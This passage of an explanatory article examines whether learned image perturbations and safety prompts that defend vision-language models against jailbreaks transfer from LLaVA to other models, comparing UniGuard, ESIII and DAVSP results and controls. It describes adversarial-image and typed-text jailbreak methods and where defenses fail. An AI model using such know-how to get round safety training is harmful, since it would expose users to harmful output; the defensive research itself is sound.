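# Why input-space safety perturbations transfer across different multimodal models

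## What a safety patch is and what it means for one to transfer

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one kind of data. The models discussed here, also called vision-language models, take images and text and answer in text. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but that training has gaps. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused. A safety patch is a defense against jailbreaks that takes few resources. The defender leaves the model unchanged and adds something to every input: faint noise over the image, a border around it, or text next to the user's question. A safety perturbation is a patch made of learned values added to the image's own pixels.

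Learning a perturbation requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Defenders therefore optimize the perturbation on a source model whose weights are public, which fits it to that model's weights. Several research groups have nevertheless reported that the same patch, unchanged, also makes other models safer. In *UNIGUARD*, Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024) optimized image noise and a text suffix on the open model LLaVA-1.5 and reported fewer harmful answers from four target models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro, whose weights are secret. Transfer means that a patch's effect carries over from a source model to a target model in this way.

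The noise looks like static to a person, and it is not obvious why static fitted to one network should make another network, with different weights and often different components, more likely to refuse. But the patch in that experiment also contained text, which means much the same to every language model. Part of the puzzle is therefore whether the noise or the text caused the increase in refusals.

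### From image to answer

Most open multimodal models connect two large, separately trained networks, a vision encoder and a language model, through a small third network called a projector. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is the standard example. Its vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP divides an image into small squares and computes a vector for each. The projector then maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, so an image $X$ with encoder output $Z = g(X)$ became $H = WZ$. The vectors in $H$ have the same length as word vectors, and the language model, a chat model named Vicuna, receives them in one sequence with the words of the question. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time,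 computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step.

Much of the work on safety patches uses LLaVA-1.5, which keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a small neural network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists its parts as a 24-layer CLIP encoder for images 336 pixels wide, a two-layer projector and, in the smaller version, a 32-layer Vicuna with seven billion weights. The encoder divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 576 vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, but with a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and a projector that merges each block of two by two vectors into one. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from several layers of the encoder into matching layers of the language model, so a change to the pixels enters the language model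 at more than one depth.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, write the whole pipeline as one formula:

$$y = \mathcal{M}([\,W \cdot E(i),\; t\,])$$

Here $i$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $W$ the projector, $t$ the text, $\mathcal{M}$ the language model and $y$ the answer. A change to the text reaches $\mathcal{M}$ directly, but $E$ and $W$ transform a change to the pixels before it reaches $\mathcal{M}$. A target model may have a different $E$, a different $W$ or both.

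Some newer models instead learn from image and text tokens together from the start of training. This approach is called early fusion, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes it as increasingly common. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines a strict form in which a single network takes tokens of every kind. However, a jointly trained model can still have an encoder. For example, Qwen3.5 learned from interleaved text, images and video and, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), still has one.

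### Learning a change to the input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The defender learns a safety perturbation by freezing the weights and adjusting the pixels instead.

The loss can reward safe text or penalize harmful text. Hao and colleagues do the former. They start from a blank image, ask the model to describe it accurately, and change the image until the model's likeliest "description" is a set of safety instructions, among them "Safety takes the highest priority". If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the instructions, $t_d$ is the request for a description and $\delta$ is the image under construction, the loss is

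$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p(s_j \mid t_d, \delta),$$

which falls as the instructions become more probable. Oh and colleagues work from the other end. They take an image that someone has already optimized to jailbreak the model, add noise to it, and minimize the log-probability that the model will produce sentences from a collection of 574 harmful strings. A third option is to look inside the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, add a term to the loss that depends on the model's internal activations, and they train a border 30 pixels wide instead of noise.

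Every step from the pixels to the output probabilities is differentiable, so the defender can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one entry for each color value of each pixel, about 339,000 entries for an image 336 pixels square, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The usual way to exploit it is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack on image classifiers. For a defender who wants the loss to go down, it repeats one update:

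$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

In words:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to the image, run the model and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the language model, the projector and the encoder to get the gradient at the pixels.
3. Move every color value by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever lowers the loss.
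4. Apply the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$: wherever a value of $\delta$ has gone beyond $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, set it back to that limit.

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the picture usable. Digital images commonly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Oh and colleagues used steps of 1/255 and limits between 16/255 and 64/255, so the strictest limit let each value change by at most 16 levels. A border needs no such limit because it covers none of the picture, but the picture has to shrink to make room for it.

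Mądry and colleagues also examined where the procedure ends up when an attacker uses it to raise the loss of a small image classifier. For individual images, they restarted the search from as many as 100,000 random points inside the permitted range. The final loss was nearly the same each time, but the perturbations were distinct, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Many different perturbations can therefore be about equally good on the source model. If the same holds for safety perturbations, the source model's loss does not distinguish the ones that will also work on other models.

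Text can't be adjusted in small steps because tokens are discrete, so Oh and colleagues use a search. They start with a suffix of 16 random tokens and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector of one token. The inner product of this gradient with each candidate token's vector gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if that candidate replaced the current token. They test each of the 100 most promising candidates in the model, keep the best and move on to the next position. The resulting suffix tends to be ungrammatical and contain special symbols. As an alternative, they wrote the suffix "DO NOT include harmful content in your response" by hand. Since this required no gradient or source model, its success on many models would need little explanation.

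### Universal changes and the first evidence of transfer

A change to the input is universal if it works for all inputs, or nearly all. A safety patch has to be universal, since the defender cannot run thousands of gradient steps for each incoming question. Universality is separate from transfer, which means working across models, and a patch can have either property without the other. Training does not always optimize for universality directly. Hao and colleagues optimize on a blank image and Oh and colleagues on a single adversarial image, and both then test the result on images that were not used in the optimization.

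All these tools come from attacks on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that a change too small to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. They named such images adversarial examples and showed that they transfer between networks. They split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network from the first half caused only 5.9% errors in a network of the same design from the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the adversarial changes by about 40% on average, errors rose to 43%, while random noise of matching size still caused only 2.7%. The enlarged changes caused 27% errors from the second network to the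 first, so transfer was partial and uneven even between networks of the same design.

An early explanation came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks respond to small changes in an almost linear way. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight whose average size is $m$. If every value shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is large, however small $\varepsilon$ may be. One gradient step is then enough to build an adversarial example, and their "fast gradient sign method" is just that, projected gradient descent cut down to a single step of size $\varepsilon$. The linear picture also gives a condition for transfer. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ alters the target model's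 loss by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} \approx \delta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}.$$

An attack transfers if this product is positive and large enough. A safety perturbation has to lower its loss, so it needs a negative product. The change can be far from the best one for the target and still work if it points partly in the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to happen because models trained on the same task learn similar functions, but their test only partly supported the explanation. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on two other models. When a simple linear classifier also got an example wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the first network 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of model, the figure was 54.3%.

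Universal perturbations followed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector $v$, no larger than a limit $\xi$, that changes the label $\hat{k}(x)$ of almost every natural image $x$:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

In this formula $\delta$ is the largest share of images whose labels may stay the same. They found such vectors for all six networks they tried, and called them "doubly universal" because they worked across networks as well as images. How well the vectors transferred varied a good deal. A perturbation computed on the network VGG-19 changed the labels of 77.8% of images on VGG-19 itself, 73.5% on its close relative VGG-16 and between 53% and 64% on the other four. One computed on GoogLeNet changed 78.9% on GoogLeNet itself but only 39%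 to 46% on the other five. On one of the networks, random vectors changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%.

Researchers thus knew that perturbations can transfer between classifiers before anyone trained a safety patch, but transfer was never guaranteed. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that different models have boundaries between labels that lie close to one another, but also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur.

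A safety patch uses these methods for the opposite goal, so showing that it transfers takes different evidence. Random noise seldom makes a good classifier fail, so when a perturbation made for another model does, chance is an unlikely explanation. But developers have already trained most of these multimodal models to refuse, and a plain written reminder may be enough to trigger refusal. If a target model refuses more often with the patch than without it, that alone does not show that anything learned on the source model has carried over.

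### Three measures of transfer

Papers on safety patches report several quantities under the name of transfer. Let $R$ be the resist rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a target model resists. Measure it three times on the same requests: with no defense, with a control, and with the full patch. The control contains everything in the patch except the part under study. For a patch that combines learned noise with a written safety sentence, the natural control is the sentence alone. Then:

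$$\text{safety on the target} = R_{\text{patch}}$$

$$\text{gain over no defense} = R_{\text{patch}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

$$\text{patch gain} = R_{\text{patch}} - R_{\text{control}}$$

Many papers instead give the attack success rate $A$, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If the same judge labels every answer harmful or harmless, then $R = 100 - A$, and the two differences change sign but not size. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable, however, because the judges differ. Hao and colleagues use a classifier trained on human safety ratings, Oh and colleagues use a tool that scores toxic language, and Zhang and colleagues use a general language model.

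The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose a defender trains noise on some source model, pairs it with a safety sentence and tries the pair on three targets, with these invented results:

| Target model | No defense | Sentence alone | Sentence and noise | Safety on the target | Gain over no defense | Patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 96 | **96** | 6 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 91 | 89 | 89 | **49** | −2 |
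| C | 50 | 55 | 75 | 75 | 25 | **20** |

Model A ends up safest, but it was nearly as safe without the patch. Model B improves most, but all of its improvement comes from the sentence, and the noise makes it two points less safe. The noise helps much only on model C, which is still the least safe of the three. A buyer choosing a product would care about final safety, but for explaining why perturbations transfer, the most important measure is how much the noise adds beyond the sentence. Measuring that requires running the control on the target model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

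Patch gain also has weaknesses. If the sentence alone brings a model's safety score to 96, the noise can add at most four points, however well it transfers. Small gains are unreliable, since one point on a test of 500 requests is only five answers. Comparing against the sentence alone shows how much the noise adds, but any noise might add as much by disturbing a malicious image. Ruling that out requires a control that combines the sentence with random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues made a similar comparison with random noise for classifiers in 2013. Finally, a model that refuses every request scores 100 for safety on the target, so all three measures also need a test on harmless questions.

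## What happened when safety patches were moved to other models

Three research groups trained a safety patch on one multimodal model and then tried it on others. The patches were UniGuard (Oh and colleagues), ESIII, or "Embedding Security Instructions Into Images" (Hao and colleagues), and DAVSP, or "Deep Aligned Visual Safety Prompt" (Zhang and colleagues). Each patch has a learned part in the image and another part in the text. All three made the models they were trained on much safer, and much of that improvement came from the image part. Only Zhang and colleagues set out to measure what the image part added on other models, and they found that it added very little.

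### Effects on the source models

Oh and colleagues tested UniGuard against images optimized to break a model's refusals, paired with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts that tend to draw offensive answers. They used Perspective API, a service that scores abusive language, to rate each answer for toxicity, identity attacks, threats, profanity and sexual content. An attack counted as successful if any of the five scores exceeded 0.5.

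On LLaVA-1.5, the source model, 81.61% of attacks succeeded with no defense. The full patch of noise and optimized suffix cut this to 25.17%, and noise with the handwritten sentence cut it to 25.69%. The rate was 38.78% with the noise alone, 56.21% with the suffix alone, and 67.36% with the sentence alone. Adding the noise therefore lowered the rate by about 42 points for the sentence and 31 points for the suffix. When Oh and colleagues halved the limit on the noise from 64/255 to 32/255, the rate with the noise alone rose from 38.78% to 53.67%.

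A model can have a low attack success rate in this test without refusing, because Perspective API detects abusive language and an incoherent answer therefore counts as safe. With the optimized suffix alone, the answers had a perplexity of 878, compared with 22 for the undefended model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a value this high suggests that many of the answers made little sense.

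Hao and colleagues used a different kind of attack and a different judge, a classifier called Beaver-dam-7B. They trained a separate defensive image for each of three models: LLaVA-1.5-13B (the larger version, with 13 billion weights), MiniGPT4-v2-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Each color value in the defensive image could differ from the blank starting image by at most 32/256. To defend a model, they added its image to every incoming picture, pixel by pixel, and put two safety instructions before the user's text. They drew these at random from the ten instructions they had trained the image to evoke.

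Their main test was MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts the harmful part of a request into the picture and keeps the text mostly innocent. They used its 1,680 requests that combine a computer-generated picture with typed words. Since they also tested the image and the sentences separately, the contribution of each is clear (attack success in percent, lower is safer):

| Source model | No defense | Sentences alone | Image alone | Both |
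|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.30 | 67.34 | 10.46 | 5.22 |
| MiniGPT4-v2-13B | 72.92 | 66.09 | 4.65 | 3.78 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85 | 83.26 | 12.84 | 2.15 |

The image added 62 to 81 points to what the sentences achieved. Results were similar on VLGuard, a second benchmark with harmful material in the picture, the text or both. Attack success was 7% to 14% with the image alone and 46% to 68% with the sentences alone.

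The choice of instructions also made a large difference. When Hao and colleagues replaced the explicit commands about how to respond with a general direction to reject harmful questions, attack success on LLaVA rose from 5.22% to 35.26%. When they instead kept all the instructions but made each one longer, it rose to 32.59%. They attribute the second result to the loss, which rewards the model for producing each instruction in full and so makes long instructions harder to build into an image.

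### A border trained on the model's activations

UniGuard and ESIII both train on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can teach a model to open with "I'm sorry" and then answer the harmful question anyway. They therefore also trained DAVSP on the source model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

They first looked for a direction in LLaVA-1.5-13B's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They took 470 harmful requests that the model consistently refused and 470 harmless ones, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each input, in layer 20. If $a_i$ are the vectors for the $N$ harmful requests and $b_j$ those for the $M$ harmless ones, the "harmfulness vector" is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

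$$v = \frac{v'}{\|v'\|}, \qquad v' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} b_j$$

The name for $v$ may be too narrow. The model refused every harmful request in the sample, so $v$ could reflect a tendency to refuse as much as recognition of harm.

For any input $x$ with activation vector $h(x)$, the projection $s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$ measures how far the activations point in this direction. Zhang and colleagues set two thresholds: $\mu_+$, the average projection of the harmful requests, and $\mu_-$, the average for the harmless ones. A single request then contributes

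$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \mu_+ - s(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ \max(0,\ s(x) - \mu_-) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

to the loss. Suppose $\mu_+$ is 5 and $\mu_-$ is 1. A harmful request with a projection of 3 adds 2 to the loss, and training changes the border to push that projection up. Once the projection passes 5, the request adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues introduced the thresholds after an earlier version without them badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, because it kept pushing harmless requests further and further down. The full loss also includes a term for the wording of the answer, with a weight of 0.1. They trained the border for 1,200 steps on 600 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 100 harmless questions.

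To check that $v$ affects refusals, they changed the activations while the model was answering, with no border on the image. In one run they added multiples of $v$ to raise every projection below $\mu_+$ to $\mu_+$, and in a second they lowered every projection above $\mu_-$ to $\mu_-$. They tested this on FigStep, a set of 500 images that show a harmful request as typed text for the model to complete. The resist rate rose from 43.0% to 70.4% in the first run and fell to 38.6% in the second. On MM-SafetyBench it rose from 90.1% to 95.1% and fell to 73.7%. The direction therefore influences refusals on the source model, but this experiment did not test whether a border trained along it has the same effect in a model with different activations.

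The border worked very well on the source model. Zhang and colleagues paired it with AdaShield-S, a handwritten safety prompt from earlier work, and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AdaShield-S alone raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's resist rate on FigStep only from 43.0% to 44.2%, while adding the border raised it to 84.2%. A border trained only on the wording of the answer reached 67.0%, so training on activations accounted for a good part of the gain.

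They also tested the other two methods' noise on the same model with the same safety prompt. ESIII's noise raised the FigStep resist rate from 44.2% to 70.8%, but UniGuard's raised it only to 46.8%. Oh and colleagues had found a much larger effect for UniGuard's noise, and the type of attack probably explains much of the difference. They optimized the noise on an adversarial image and tested it on other adversarial images, whereas FigStep's images contain typed words and no adversarial noise.

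### Results on other models

Oh and colleagues moved UniGuard unchanged from LLaVA-1.5 to MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two open models from 2023. They tested two kinds of adversarial image. In an unconstrained attack the attacker can give the pixels any values, and in a constrained attack each value can change by at most 64/255. The table gives attack success in percent:

| Model | Attack | No defense | Noise and optimized suffix | Noise and handwritten sentence |
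|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (source) | unconstrained | 81.61 | 25.17 | 25.69 |
| MiniGPT-4 | unconstrained | 37.20 | 24.98 | 25.88 |
| InstructBLIP | unconstrained | 59.80 | 59.35 | 43.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (source) | constrained | 73.73 | 19.95 | 21.52 |
| MiniGPT-4 | constrained | 41.77 | 25.94 | 21.02 |
| InstructBLIP | constrained | 58.47 | 52.34 | 41.03 |

On MiniGPT-4, the patch reduced the number of successful unconstrained attacks by about a third, regardless of which text was paired with the noise. Oh and colleagues did not report results for the noise alone or the text alone on this model, so either could be responsible for the reduction.

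The InstructBLIP results are more informative because the two versions of the patch contain the same noise and differ only in their text. Under the unconstrained attack, the version with the optimized suffix lowered attack success by less than half a point, while the one with the handwritten sentence lowered it by 16 points. If the noise alone had protected InstructBLIP, both versions should have helped, unless the suffix canceled the benefit. The simpler explanation is that the noise had little effect on this model and the handwritten sentence caused most of the reduction. Under the constrained attack, the suffix version lowered attack success by 6 points, so the noise or the suffix may have had some effect there.

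The evidence from commercial models is thinner. Oh and colleagues show the results for OpenAI's model and Gemini Pro as bars without printed values. The full paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-4V, but the abstract on the ICML 2025 website calls it GPT-4o. OpenAI's filter blocked about 30% of the adversarial prompts, and only about 10% of the rest succeeded even without UniGuard, which left little to improve. On Gemini Pro, they switched off the safety filter and saw a marked improvement when they used the noise and the handwritten sentence together. They tested no other defense on either model. Because they did not test the sentence alone, it is impossible to tell whether the noise contributed anything.

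ESIII may be better evidence that an image can transfer. Hao and colleagues took the image trained on each of their three models and used it to defend the other two, again on MM-SafetyBench. They present the rates only in a figure, which they describe as showing "excellent defensive effectiveness" and continued acceptance of harmless requests. All three models were also source models in the earlier experiment, where the sentences without a trained image left attack success between 66% and 83%. If adding an image trained on another model brings the rate far below that, the sentences cannot be the whole reason. However, they did not test random noise, so the image could still have worked merely by disturbing the picture.

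Zhang and colleagues provide the only printed figures that separate image from text on the target models. They trained the border on LLaVA-1.5-13B, moved it to three other models, and ran AdaShield-S with and without it. These are the resist rates on FigStep, in percent:

| Model | No defense | Sentence alone | Sentence and border | Patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source) | 43.0 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 40.0 |
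| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 58.0 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 |

The safety prompt without the border achieves nearly all of the improvement between the first and third columns of figures, so comparing only those columns overstates how well the patch transfers. Between them, the resist rate rises by 24 points on Qwen2-VL, 12 on DeepSeek-VL and 55 on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

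The results on MM-SafetyBench are similar. For requests that combine a generated picture with typed words, the border added 16.8 points on the source model, 0.5 on Qwen2-VL, 0.3 on DeepSeek-VL and 0.9 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across the three target models and four test sets, the border beat the prompt alone in ten of twelve comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Gains this consistent could reflect a real effect, but half of the twelve differences were below 0.3 points.

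Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which the border from LLaVA led GPT-4o to resist harmful requests. These are individual examples, so there is no rate to compare with a control.

### How much room was left for improvement

A gain of 0.6 points looks negligible, but LLaVA-1.5-7B could not have gained more, because the prompt alone had already brought it to 99.4%. This is a ceiling effect, and it is a common problem in this field. As Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, observed, recent defenses have come close to saturating the benchmarks. One way to allow for it is to ask what share of the remaining failures the border removed. With $R$ as the resist rate in percent,

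$$\text{share of failures removed} = \frac{R_{\text{patch}} - R_{\text{control}}}{100 - R_{\text{control}}}.$$

FigStep has 500 requests, so the rates convert directly into numbers of answers:

| Model | Failures with the sentence alone | Failures with sentence and border | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (source) | 279 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 163 | 148 | 9% |
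| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 0 | 100% |

By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-7B goes from the worst target to a perfect one, but that result is based on only three answers, and Qwen2-VL's 38% is based on only six. The measure corrects for the ceiling but becomes very unstable near it.

DeepSeek-VL is the most informative target because the prompt alone left 163 failures that the border could have prevented. Adding the border reduced that number by only 15, and even this reduction may be due to chance. If the two runs were independent samples, the difference of 3.0 points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. Both runs used the same requests, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the reported rates show only the net change.

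Zhang and colleagues also trained a border on Qwen2-VL itself, which gives another way to check whether the ceiling hid a larger effect. With the same prompt, that border reduced the 16 FigStep failures to 4, while the border from LLaVA reduced them to 10. The difference was greater on the MM-SafetyBench requests that combine a picture with typed words. The prompt alone reached 96.42%, compared with 96.89% with LLaVA's border and 99.12% with Qwen2-VL's own. Qwen2-VL's own border thus removed about 75% of the remaining failures, and LLaVA's removed 13%. A border could still help Qwen2-VL a good deal, but most of the benefit did not carry over from LLaVA.

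The 40-point gain on the source model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, also needs careful interpretation because that model had unusually large room for improvement. AdaShield-S hardly changed its FigStep result, but raised that of the smaller, closely related LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44.8% to 99.4%. If Zhang and colleagues had used the 7B model as the source, the patch could have added at most 0.6 points on this test, and the contrast between source and targets would have looked much smaller.

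### What the patches cost in ordinary ability

A patch that transfers is of little use if it makes the model worse at harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images that covers recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial reasoning and mathematics. All three image parts came with AdaShield-S, so its score alone is the right baseline (higher is better):

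| Defense | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.24 | 63.22 |
| AdaShield-S alone | 38.66 | 61.44 |
| With UniGuard's noise | 29.87 | 31.95 |
| With ESIII's noise | 37.63 | 55.93 |
| With DAVSP's border | 39.07 | 61.61 |

Adding UniGuard's noise to the prompt lowered LLaVA's score by about 9 more points and Qwen2-VL's by about 29, nearly half its score. ESIII's noise lowered them by 1 point and 5.5 points. DAVSP's border didn't lower scores on this test, which is plausible, since it shrinks the picture but otherwise leaves it intact. DAVSP had an advantage here because its 100 harmless training questions came from MM-Vet, though Zhang and colleagues removed them from the test. On LLaVA-Bench, from which DAVSP had no training examples, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 69.8 with no defense and 63.6 with the prompt. Adding the border left the score at 63.6, so the loss with DAVSP seems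 to come from the text. ESIII's noise lowered the score to 56.5 and UniGuard's to 49.7.

These losses are larger than those the UniGuard and ESIII papers reported. In the UniGuard paper, Oh and colleagues used 1,000 image questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8% with the optimized suffix and to 77.2% with the handwritten sentence. A-OKVQA and MM-Vet may measure different things. In Zhang and colleagues' MM-Vet results on LLaVA, UniGuard's largest loss was in writing, where the score fell from 38.5 to 22.0, and a test of short factual answers could easily miss that.

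In Hao and colleagues' own MM-Vet tests, ESIII slightly improved the scores of two of three models. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 36.8 to 38.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat from 47.9 to 48.9, while MiniGPT4-v2 fell from 14.8 to 14.6. They suggest that instructions such as "Think carefully before answering any question" encourage better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues paired ESIII's noise with AdaShield-S instead of Hao and colleagues' sentences, and this difference in text could explain part of the disagreement.

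A defender can preserve more of a model's ordinary ability by adding the DAVSP border selectively. Zhang and colleagues combined DAVSP with ECSO, a method in which the model first classifies its own answer as safe or unsafe. When they added the border only after an answer was classified as unsafe, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 1,822 on MME, another test of ordinary ability, compared with 1,602 when every image had the border. The resist rate on FigStep was 86.8%, slightly higher than with the border alone.

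### Why the studies are hard to reconcile

Hao and colleagues call the transfer of their patch robust, while Zhang and colleagues' figures show almost no transfer of the learned border. Both could be right, because the first patch is noise over the whole picture, trained to evoke particular sentences, while the second is a border trained mainly on LLaVA's activations and may suit other models less well. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this explanation by testing on other models the border they trained only on the wording of answers, but they report that version only on the source model.

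The accompanying text differs as well. The sentences in ESIII are weak by themselves, so much of the protection has to come from the image. AdaShield-S is much stronger on most models, partly because it makes them refuse too often. Hao and colleagues tested the adaptive version of AdaShield on harmless requests built in the style of MM-SafetyBench. Qwen-VL-Chat's pass rate, the share of these requests it answered acceptably, fell from 97% to 37% with AdaShield but stayed at 97% with ESIII. If AdaShield-S has a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its 99.4% on FigStep could mean that the model refuses almost any request of that form. Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests contain only harmful requests, so they cannot rule this out.

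The groups disagree on how unsafe the undefended models are. Hao and colleagues report that 78% of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B succeed on the picture-and-text requests of MM-SafetyBench, while Zhang and colleagues report a resist rate of 65.5%, which means that about 34% succeed. One likely reason is that the groups used different judges. Another is that Zhang and colleagues removed 600 "challenging" requests from the test to use for training, which may have left the easier ones.

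A decisive experiment would use the same attack, judge and safety sentence for all the patches and test four conditions on every target: the sentence alone, the sentence with the learned image part, the sentence with random values of the same size, and the sentence with an image part trained on the target itself. Zhang and colleagues ran the first two on all their targets and the fourth on Qwen2-VL. They tested a border of random pixels only on the source model. None of the three groups compared learned and random pixels on a target, which would show whether the learned pattern itself transfers. Repeated training runs would also help, since many gains on target models are smaller than a percentage point and could depend on the random choices made in one run.

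### Later patches and newer models

Much of the later research on protective input changes studies other questions. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a trained text suffix with tools that clean the incoming image and text. It was tested on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Gemini, but the method mainly transfers text between models. *Attack as Defense* (Li, Wang and Fang, 2025) adds protective perturbations to the image, meant to disrupt an attack before it reaches the language model. It also adds a safety prompt, which again raises the question of which part provides the protection.

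In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a learned perturbation for privacy. The owner of a photograph adds it before posting the picture online, so that a multimodal model refuses when someone asks it to analyze the picture. Shao and colleagues report that this works on six models and four datasets. Random noise, image purification and adversarial training weakened the protection but also made the models less accurate or slower. The results show that small pixel changes can trigger refusals in many models, but they don't establish transfer, because one can optimize a separate perturbation for each model.

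A shared test bed would make comparisons easier, and *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides one with 13 attacks and 15 defenses. So far, the figures for UniGuard, ESIII and DAVSP all come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In a newer model such as Qwen3-VL, a perturbation made for LLaVA would reach the language model by a rather different route.

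## First explanation: models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data

A perturbation made for one model should affect another if both have learned to respond to the same faint patterns in images. The best-known version of this idea comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using any helpful pattern, such as the shape of a dog's ears or a faint texture common in pictures of dogs. An attacker can alter the texture without changing anything a person would notice. Because the texture is in the pictures, separately trained classifiers tend to learn it, and an attack on it will work on those that do.

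### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define these terms for a task with two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It could measure how furry the object in the picture is, or something with no name. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

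$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst permitted change $\delta$ for every image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma = 0$. It helps predict the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

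The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose $f$ is a weighted sum of the 3,072 color values in a 32×32-pixel image, with weights of average size 0.01. An attacker who can shift each value by up to 8/255 can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by about 0.96. A feature with a usefulness of 0.5 then drops to −0.46 and becomes misleading.

Ilyas and colleagues add that the weights help the model make correct predictions. If the weights were an accident of one training run, we would have no reason to expect other models to learn them.

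### Learning from mislabeled pictures

The main evidence is an experiment in which the only correct information about the labels is in the perturbations:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class and use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier assign the image to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the new class. A person now sees a picture of a cat labeled "dog".
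4. Train a fresh classifier on these images alone.
5. Test it on clean, correctly labeled images that it has never seen.

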